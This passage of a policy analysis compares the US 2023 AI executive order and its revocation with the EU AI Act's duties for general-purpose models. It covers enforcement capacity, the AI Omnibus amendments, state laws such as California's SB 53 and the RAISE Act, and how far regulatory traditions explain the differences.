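On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission responded that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations would be the first formal cases under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*.

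Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The case would then focus less on whether the companies had to report the incidents, which depends on the Act's narrow list of harms. But the exemption for research and testing would still be an obstacle, and Stanciuc notes that legal experts questioned whether the Act reaches that far.

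Timing is also a problem, because the intrusion at Hugging Face happened in July, when the duties in Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before 2 August, when that power took effect. The argument would not cover a breach that continued after that date, for example if a company still had not properly assessed the risks of its tests. Nor would it cover incomplete answers to the Commission's questions.

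### The criticism of the office's size and pace

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. If 40 did, the unit would have less than one person per model, even before counting time spent on incidents.

Before the enforcement powers took effect, Virkkunen was asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. The question followed news of the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Virkkunen replied that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also helping, and Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos. She added that from August companies would have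 to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models.

The EU arrangement deals with legal authority better than with the capacity to use it. A power to demand access to a model is useful only if someone can test the model competently. The Commission can bring in outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But most panel members have jobs elsewhere, so they cannot replace permanent staff. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 without any power to demand access, while no evaluation under Article 92 is publicly known.

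In November, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for tougher enforcement in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with its stronger powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

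The letter also argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. It asked the EU to build the capacity to check them, including how much compute a company has used and how its models performed in tests. This seems the stronger of the two criticisms, because the Commission can fine a company for a false answer only if it discovers that the answer is false.

The criticism of the office's pace is harder to judge. The first requests went out quickly, and five months from the Hugging Face intrusion to a possible formal case is not slow by the Commission's standards. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the social network X two years after opening proceedings in December 2023.

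The delay is partly due to the order in which the Act lets the AI Office use its powers. To check a provider's compliance, the office can evaluate a model only after the information it has requested proves insufficient. This restriction does not apply to investigations of systemic risks, which the office could have begun in August. A two-year case would also be awkward because the company might have replaced the model several times before a decision.

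## Revocation in Washington, amendment in Brussels

A two-year investigation is possible only if the rules last that long. The US reporting duty lasted less than 15 months before President Trump ended it on the first day of his second term. The EU took more than eight months to amend the Act and left the duties for general-purpose models almost unchanged.

### How the order ended

Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked 78 earlier presidential actions. Executive Order 14110 was 59th on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Order 14148's statement of purpose criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but does not mention AI. Trump could revoke the 2023 order without a vote, public consultation or a reason specific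 to AI.

Order 14148 revoked Order 14110, and Trump named it as the revoking order in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House. Some publications wrongly name Order 14179, which he signed three days after Order 14148. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a briefing by the law firm Akin, credits Order 14179 with revoking several of Biden's directives. One of Trump's later orders also describes the revocation as "pursuant to" Order 14179. Order 14179 actually told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to undo whatever hindered American leadership in AI.

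The revocation removed BIS's instruction to collect reports from developers but left the underlying statutory power in place. By September 2024 the Commerce Department had received the first survey responses from major developers and computing providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Order 14148 did not require BIS to return or destroy the responses. No later round of the survey is publicly known.

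BIS's draft rule on quarterly reports never took effect. ARI, a US advocacy group on AI policy, notes that the Biden administration also left the rule for cloud companies unfinished. Under Trump's general freeze on new regulations, ARI adds, that rule could not advance without a fresh review. The cloud rule still has a legal basis because the national emergency over cyberattacks that it relied on remains in effect.

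A final rule would have been harder to remove. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed to add the quarterly reporting requirement to the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of binding agency rules. Revoking the order would not have deleted the requirement. The bureau would have had to issue another rule, normally after taking public comments. But it had published its draft only four months before the change of president, and a new administration could have stopped enforcing even a final rule while it worked on the repeal.

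### Where the 10^26 threshold survived

After the order was revoked, two states put its compute threshold into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, an issue that BIS's draft left open.

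| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

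Unlike the order, both laws require developers to report incidents. But most of California's categories of reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt, may not have to be reported.

California also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so its rules, like the order, cover models that the public cannot use. The penalties are higher than those for withholding a report from BIS but far lower than the EU's.

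### The order against state laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to stop the states from regulating AI too heavily. In it, he warns of "50 different regulatory regimes" and calls for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard (Federal Register, 2025).

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. The department also had to make states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

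The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, then had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This was the closest Order 14365 came to the 2023 reporting duty, but it did not specify what developers would have to report.

Three tasks were due on 11 March 2026. By late April, the administration had not completed or publicly announced any of them, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). One was the Commerce Department's list. The FCC's 90-day period starts only when that list appears, so the delay also held up the disclosure standard.

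### The voluntary framework of June 2026

Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, brought back federal review of advanced models in a different form. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government uses a classified benchmark to test how good a model is at cyberattack and defence. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access to it for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

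Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, and they may need to because they cannot look up the test.

| | Order of 2023 | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| How it selects models | Training compute | Performance on a classified cyber benchmark |
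| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model |
| When | Throughout development | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Who decides which models count | The Commerce Department | The NSA director |
| If a developer refuses | Possible prosecution | No penalty |

Access to a model is more useful than a report on it, because officials can run their own tests. But the new framework covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not qualify. The 2023 order also covered biological weapons and self-copying.

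The other weakness is that developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do so, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to CIO Dive, a technology news site. Trump refused to sign that draft on 21 May after technology executives and some of his advisers objected that 90 days was too long.

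### Pressure outside the framework

Order 14409 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but within weeks the administration was restricting releases by other means. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the administration imposed export controls that blocked the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. By the end of June it had lifted some of the restrictions on Anthropic but had not explained why the rest remained.

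Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the result as "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Khan is not a neutral judge of Biden's successor, but an industry association made a similar complaint about case-by-case decisions and asked for a formal process. In June 2026, developers therefore had fewer formal duties than under Biden but were less certain that they could release their products.

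In June, the White House also urged Meta to submit its models to the reviews, as OpenAI, Google and others already did (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The administration had still not released the framework under Order 14409 by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system. According to Conner, outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The AI Office in Brussels can demand access to a model under Article 92, so a developer could face an American request to keep a model from foreign officials and a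 European demand for access to it.

### Federal bills in late 2026

Congress could end the uncertainty with a statute, but by early December 2026 it had not passed a general law on testing or reporting for large models. The Congressional Research Service describes two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would cover transparency, risk assessment and security testing, but in July it was only a discussion draft. By late June, a House Republican had also introduced a bill that would make AI companies report serious safety incidents, according to a PYMNTS headline.

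Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### How the EU amended the Act

The Digital Omnibus on AI (usually called the AI Omnibus) went through the same legislative procedure as the Act. The Commission proposed it as part of a larger package of changes to EU digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) records when the member states' representatives accepted the compromise text. The other dates come mostly from the Official Journal of the European Union.

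| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| 20 January 2026 | The EU's data protection bodies give their opinion |
| 13 May 2026 | Member states' representatives confirm the compromise |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves the text |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council sign the regulation |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes it |
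| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force |

The process took 250 days, which is quick for an EU law. The EU had to move quickly because the main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August. If the process had taken another week, companies would briefly have had to follow rules that the EU had already decided to postpone.

#### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

The new date for most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, is 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved by a year to 2 August 2028. According to the AI Omnibus, the dates moved mainly because the technical standards companies need were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise those companies.

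For some products, the delay amounts to an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling recruitment software in November 2027 can still sell the same version in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

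The amendments also made the Act stricter in places, most visibly by banning systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual deepfakes.

#### What changed for general-purpose models

The AI Omnibus changed several rules around the main duties for model providers, but it did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain those duties and the compute threshold. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the Omnibus neither suspended nor deferred the duties.

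The original Act let the Commission approve a code of practice by a formal legal measure and give it general validity across the EU. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission can only assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. According to the preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance with the law. The Commission can therefore no longer make the Code of Practice generally valid in this way, which removes one risk for providers that refused to sign it, such as Meta.

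Model providers may now also process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. They must delete the data afterwards, among other safeguards.

The AI Office gained more than the providers did. It became the only supervisor of most AI systems built by the company that developed the underlying model, which would normally include a chatbot such as ChatGPT. For these systems, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its records and question its staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. With an annual turnover of €20 billion, that could be about €2.7 million a day.

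These powers apply to systems, so the AI Office still cannot use them to enforce the model duties in Articles 53 and 55. The distinction may be hard to maintain in an inspection, because the same engineers often work on both the chatbot and the model.

The new rules for AI systems also let a company decline to answer a "simple request" for information. Model providers did not gain this right, because Article 91, which governs requests to them, did not change.

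### What it would take to repeal each text

Trump could revoke the 2023 order alone and with immediate effect. To repeal the Act, the Commission would first have to propose it, since Parliament and the Council cannot normally start the process. A majority in Parliament would then have to agree, as would at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A group of four or more states with over 35% of the population could block the repeal.

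No single government can therefore end the Act, and neither can the Commission, even if its priorities change.

The slow procedure also delays regulation. Biden's order led to a mandatory survey within three months of his signature. The EU needed more than three years to agree on the Act, and another year passed before the first model duties applied. The speed of executive orders also helped Trump in June 2026, when he restored some federal oversight through Order 14409 without waiting for Congress.

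### How durable the EU rules are

The AI Omnibus is good evidence that legislation protected the model rules. The EU reopened the Act when companies and some governments wanted lighter regulation, but left the duties of model providers intact. Raposo (2026), who argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, complains that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and only bought Brussels time.

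When Trump revoked the order, the 10^26 threshold disappeared from federal policy on developers' reports. It remained in California's law, which the president could challenge only through lawsuits, funding conditions and federal agencies.

But legal force alone did not prevent delay. The Act's rules for high-risk systems had the same force as the model rules, and the EU postponed them a few days before they were due to apply. The model rules, by contrast, had already applied for almost a year. They also had a finished Code of Practice and a single supervisor in Brussels, so the EU could not justify delaying them by pointing to missing standards or national authorities.

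That justification is open to abuse, because a government that dislikes a rule can prepare for it slowly and then argue that nobody is ready. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for supervision, which were due in August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

The Commission can also narrow the model rules without reopening the Act. If it raised the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP, for example, Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it and no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. The change would take effect unless Parliament or the Council objected within three months, or six if either asked for more time, whereas a repeal would need both to vote in favour. The Commission can change its guidelines even more easily, because they don't go through this process.

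Enforcement leaves the most room for political pressure, because the Commission decides when to investigate and whether to fine. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. According to a Commission official, however, OpenAI had informed the Commission before the public, which contradicts Benifei's claim about the blog post. The office's limited use of its powers so far is weak evidence of political pressure, since a small staff and real doubts about what the Act covers could explain it just as well.

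To address the staffing problem, the AI Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but makes this subject to the normal budget procedure. Parliament and the Council can therefore weaken enforcement through the budget without changing any duty in the Act.

An EU duty that the Commission enforces cautiously is still worth more than the US reporting duty, which ended when the order was revoked on 20 January 2025. A provider that neglects its risk assessments today cannot be sure that the Commission will still be cautious next year.

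## How far two regulatory traditions explain the differences

Comparisons of the order and the Act often attribute the differences to two regulatory traditions. On this account, the US government first gathers information about a new technology and leaves most of the response to existing agencies, while the EU sets duties in advance, as it does for toys and machines. The account is largely right about AI policy as a whole, but less so about the rules for large models. Legal powers, commercial interests and the purpose of each text also explain some of the differences.

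### The case for two traditions

The US has no general federal law on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that by May 2025 Congress had enacted fewer than 30 of the hundreds of bills mentioning AI introduced since 2017. Nearly half of those enacted were provisions in spending or defence laws, and none created broad powers to regulate AI. Federal agencies mostly apply existing laws. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force endorsed this sector-by-sector approach and recommended that Congress proceed in small steps.

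The US approach predates modern AI. Raul and Mushka (2024), in *The U.S. Plans to 'Lead the Way' on Global AI Policy*, point to a 1996 law in which Congress shielded websites from liability and said it wanted an internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Rules for online business came instead from the states, companies' own codes and the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive practices. Raul and Mushka describe the 2023 order as largely sectoral too, apart from its treatment of the largest models.

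Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, link this pattern to a distrust of centralised power in the American system of government. They also see a practical advantage in the pattern, because a health or transport agency already has experts who can turn a broad goal into a workable rule.

EU product-safety law puts duties on the manufacturer before a product goes on sale, and authorities can have it withdrawn if it later proves unsafe. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that the Act follows this structure, with the provider of an AI system in the manufacturer's place. For example, a company that sells AI recruitment software must document the software and assess its risks before the sale, then monitor it afterwards.

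The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models use many of the same mechanisms as product law. They apply to a "provider" that places a model "on the market", and they allow for withdrawal and recall. Because product law mainly covers goods that reach the market, lawyers could dispute whether the Act covered OpenAI's tests in July 2026. The US duty, by contrast, applied from the planning stage.

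### The EU does not require a licence

Some comparisons overstate the contrast by describing EU regulation in ways that don't fit the rules for large models. Chun and colleagues write that EU rules "prohibit activities unless explicitly permitted", and *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) lists "licensing requirements" among the Act's tools.

The four duties in Article 55, reproduced in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, concern how a provider behaves. A provider does not need approval before releasing a model, although the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later.

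The Act bans a list of practices, such as social scoring, and lets companies do anything else as long as they meet any duties that apply, whereas a licensing system bans whatever has not been approved. Chun and colleagues themselves note that the Act leaves minimal-risk systems unregulated. The Act comes closest to licensing in its rules for high-risk systems, some of which need a certificate from an outside body before they go on sale.

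China comes much closer to requiring prior permission. According to Chun and colleagues, generative models there must pass a government review and be registered before the public can use them. By March 2024, companies had registered 546 AI models, about 70 of them large language models.

One of the clearest proposals for licensing large models came from the United States. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop general-purpose models, according to Brookings. Congress did not adopt the plan.

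### Both governments departed from their usual methods

The product-safety tradition gave the EU little reason to regulate models. Product law concerns finished goods with an intended use, whereas a general-purpose model is more like a component that thousands of companies can use for different things. The Commission's April 2021 draft only required suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate, where appropriate, with the companies that built systems on them.

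The EU borrowed from its laws on online platforms when it wrote duties for general-purpose AI models. Kutterer compares the Act's two tiers with the Digital Services Act, which sets basic duties for all platforms and heavier ones for very large platforms. A provider's right to contest its classification resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act that lets a large technology company dispute that it is a "gatekeeper". Both laws, which date from 2022, support the view that the EU prefers to set duties in advance, but they are a recent part of that tradition and have little to do with safety rules for toys or machines.

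The US reporting duty was also unusual because it covered a technology regardless of its use. The Congressional Research Service classes it as regulation of AI technology itself rather than of a sector. Brookings describes the government's earlier approach as laissez-faire. For large models, then, the US and the EU departed from their usual approaches, sectoral regulation and product safety law respectively, at about the same time.

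### The negotiation of the EU's model rules

The EU's member states did not agree that models needed binding duties. In 2021, the draft written under Slovenia's Council presidency expressly excluded general-purpose AI. France, which took over the presidency in early 2022, added a section on it. The position that the Council adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI but left the details for later. Providers could avoid these requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms of service.

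The European Parliament was slower, so it had time to react. Its position of 14 June 2023 required developers of foundation models, a common name for general-purpose models, to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, and to involve independent experts. Parliament had to add a new article to do this (Euronews, 2024).

Spain, which chaired the Council at the time, proposed a compromise with stricter rules for the most powerful models. On 18 November, less than three weeks before the decisive talks, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing it. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called this a U-turn.

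#### What the three governments wanted

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and dividing them into two tiers. It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. The only mandatory element was a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits. The card could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of studies on bias and red-teaming.

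A new body could help write guidelines and check how developers applied them. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem, the EU could introduce them after an observation period and a study of the failures.

The governments defended this plan by appealing to the EU's regulatory tradition. They argued that the Act regulates uses of AI and "not the technology as such", and that risks lie in applications rather than in models. They also wanted to rely on European standards under the EU's existing framework for products. Policymakers could therefore use the product-safety tradition to argue against duties for models as easily as for them.

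The plan from the governments of the EU's three largest economies also resembled the US approach. It would have required developers to describe their models and tests but not to make the models safer, much like the US order issued three weeks earlier. The US reports went to the government in confidence, whereas the plan's model cards were also meant to inform other companies. These governments would probably not have proposed such a plan if tradition alone decided how they regulate.

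#### How the dispute ended

Negotiators from Parliament and the Council met on 6 December and talked for 22 hours. By the next day they had provisionally agreed on rules for foundation models that were close to a Commission compromise, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out*. The deal kept codes, but to complement binding rules rather than replace them. It also kept the two tiers that the three governments had opposed.

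The member states still had to approve the deal. France, Germany and Italy have almost half the EU's population, so they needed only one more country to block it. Germany agreed on 30 January 2024, after the FDP, a liberal party in its coalition government, dropped its objections. France was the last to agree. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that it agreed after securing regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk and a reference to business secrecy in the Act's preamble. On 2 February the member states' representatives approved the text unanimously.

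### Whose companies the rules affected

Most developers that could train the largest models were American, so strict EU rules would mainly burden foreign companies, while many European businesses would benefit from better information about the models they used. The same rules in the US would burden a domestic industry that the government wanted to keep ahead of China's.

The 2023 dispute fits this explanation well. France and Germany had the most to lose, and both asked for lighter rules, whatever their regulatory tradition. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were two of the few European companies developing large models. Reuters journalist Foo reported that both companies had lobbied their governments, and Agence Europe describes the French and German resistance as an effort to protect national champions.

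The interests of France and Germany explain why they objected to binding rules and what France obtained, but not why the rules survived. They survived partly because Parliament insisted on them and partly because most member states had no comparable company to protect.

The interests explanation is weaker for the United States because the order's reporting duty left out foreign developers with no US presence. A government mainly concerned with its companies' competitive position would not normally burden them while exempting such competitors. Still, the burden was small, and it might have met more resistance if the order had required expensive tests.

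### What each government had the power to do

President Biden had no new statute on AI. The Defense Production Act let the government demand information, but no law let the president order every developer to make its models safe. EU legislators could add duties for models to a bill that was already two and a half years old.

Timing helped the EU a great deal, and its rules partly reflect the slowness of its Parliament. If the Act had passed in 2022, it would probably have contained no serious duties for models, and the Commission would have had to propose an amendment from scratch after ChatGPT's release.

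A good objection to this explanation is that Biden may have been able to demand more and chose not to. Raul and Mushka argue that the order left open the possibility of "significant government intervention" if it proved necessary. They cite a power in the defence statute to keep critical technologies available from reliable sources and restricted to them. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block the release of two Anthropic models, which also shows that a president can put strong pressure on individual companies.

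Controlling the supply or export of a technology is different from requiring all its developers to assess and reduce risks to the public. It is hard to find a US statute that would have supported a duty as broad as Article 55 of the AI Act. A court might well have struck down such a duty, since even the order's reporting duty drew serious legal criticism.

The president's limited powers do not explain why Congress failed to pass a law. Regulatory tradition may be part of the reason, because many of the bills favoured voluntary guidelines and reports on companies' own tests. But Congress was not simply hostile to regulation. Scannell's *The executive order that proved Brussels right* reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Disagreement between the parties and lobbying by companies could also explain the lack of a federal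 law.

#### California as a test

California helps separate the effect of legal powers from the effect of regulatory tradition. It shares the American regulatory tradition and is home to many of the largest AI companies, but its legislature can write general duties into law.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to test such models before release, write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, get a yearly outside audit and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill was stricter than the EU AI Act in some respects, since Article 55 of the Act does not explicitly require a shutdown capability or a yearly audit.

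Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected to standards based only on a model's size and computing resources, and wanted the rules to consider whether companies used a model in risky settings. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument ten months earlier. California's later law, SB 53, relies more on disclosure.

The bill's passage is fairly strong evidence that legal powers matter, because American legislators who had the power to impose safety duties voted to do so. The veto could reflect tradition, interests or both. Newsom's stated reason sounds like the usual American preference for regulating how AI is used, but a governor of California also has an obvious interest in keeping AI companies in the state.

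### What each text was for

The order's reporting duty was meant to give the government information for national defence. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) finds that the order's most expansive new steps concerned national security risks from the most advanced, or "frontier", models. The Act's purpose is much broader. Article 1, in the text from ETO AGORA, lists its aims as improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment.

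These purposes explain several differences that regulatory tradition explains poorly. A defence official who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon has little use for its developer's copyright policy. The Act is concerned with the market and with rights, so it requires a public summary of training content and documentation for business customers. European publishers and software companies can use this information, but they don't need a secret report on how an American laboratory guards its model weights.

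The order as a whole had broad aims too. Chun and colleagues count nine requirements on bias and civil rights, nine on consumer protection and six on privacy, compared with 27 on safety and security. But the first three groups mainly assigned work to federal agencies. Purpose therefore explains what the order required of model developers better than it explains American AI policy in general.

Purpose is also hard to separate from legal means. A duty based on a defence statute needed a defence purpose, so BIS would have had to describe the reports in those terms even if the White House mainly wanted to protect consumers. Raul and Mushka observe that presenting AI as a national security matter was legally useful, because American courts defer considerably to the president on defence. The EU, by contrast, could hardly have written the Act as a law on defence information, because national security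 remains the responsibility of its member states. The Act excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The evidence of convergence

The two sets of model rules have more in common than some comparisons of the two traditions would suggest. Both use a training-compute threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, had described the idea and given 10^26 FLOP as an example. The order used that number three months later. According to Kutterer, EU negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26 before settling on 10^25. Chun and colleagues report that this was a compromise between 10^24 and 10^26, with Parliament and the Commission on opposing sides. The EU could have ended up with the American threshold if the bargaining had gone slightly differently.

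Both governments also depended on developers' own compute estimates and test results. Kutterer warns that this reliance on self-reporting could slow the EU's codes and make them less effective. The Commission has since gained the power to test models itself, so the two systems differ more in what officials can do with a report than in who writes it.

Much of the content came from industry practice. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House they would test their models and share information about risks. Eight more followed in September, and the order built on these promises. That year OpenAI and Anthropic also published safety policies that matched levels of protection to levels of danger, and the EU's Code of Practice later required companies to use a similar structure. The G7, whose members include the US, France, Germany and Italy,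 agreed on a voluntary code in October 2023.

American states have since moved closer to the EU by adopting binding rules. The main examples for large models are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. By late April 2025, legislators in at least 48 states had also introduced more than 1,000 bills mentioning AI that year, according to the Congressional Research Service. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) therefore recommends comparing all of each country's AI rules instead of looking for a single AI law.

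Scannell, an Irish lawyer, goes further and argues that the real difference was in how uniform the rules were, rather than in the amount of regulation. The EU made one set of rules for 27 countries, while American states each made their own. In Scannell's view, President Trump even moved the US closer to the EU with his December 2025 order against state laws, because he accepted that AI needs uniform rules.

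This correction is useful for AI regulation in general, but it goes too far for large models, where the amount of regulation still matters. Two sides that both want uniform rules still agree on little if one wants uniform duties and the other wants to remove most of them. The state laws on large models also focus on published safety plans and incident reports, whereas the Act directly requires providers to reduce systemic risks.

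### Which explanation fits which difference

The table gives the best explanation for each main difference between the two sets of model rules.

| Difference | Best explanation | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| The order required reports, while the Act also requires testing and risk reduction | Legal means | Firm for the US. In the EU, tradition and lucky timing also helped |
| The US acted through an order instead of a statute | Congress passed no law | Firm as a description, but the reasons for Congress's inaction are uncertain |
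| The US duty began with plans for a model, while the EU's duties depend on the market | Product-safety tradition in the EU, defence purpose in the US | Fairly firm |
| Only the Act covers copyright, business customers and fundamental rights | Purpose | Firm |
| The Commission has much stronger penalties and can withdraw models | Legal means | Firm, because BIS had to use an existing statute while the EU could write new powers |
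| The US threshold was ten times higher | Bargaining in the EU | Tentative, because the evidence comes from accounts of closed negotiations |

Commercial interests are not the main explanation for any row of the table, though they probably affected several. They are most visible in the concessions France obtained, which still matter. For example, the power to update the threshold gave France and Germany a way to seek lighter rules in 2025 without amending the Act.

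Tradition is most convincing as an explanation for the legal forms each government chose, such as the EU's market-based duties, and least convincing for how strict the rules were. Within a year, three European governments proposed little more than disclosure, while an American legislature voted for mandatory safety tests.
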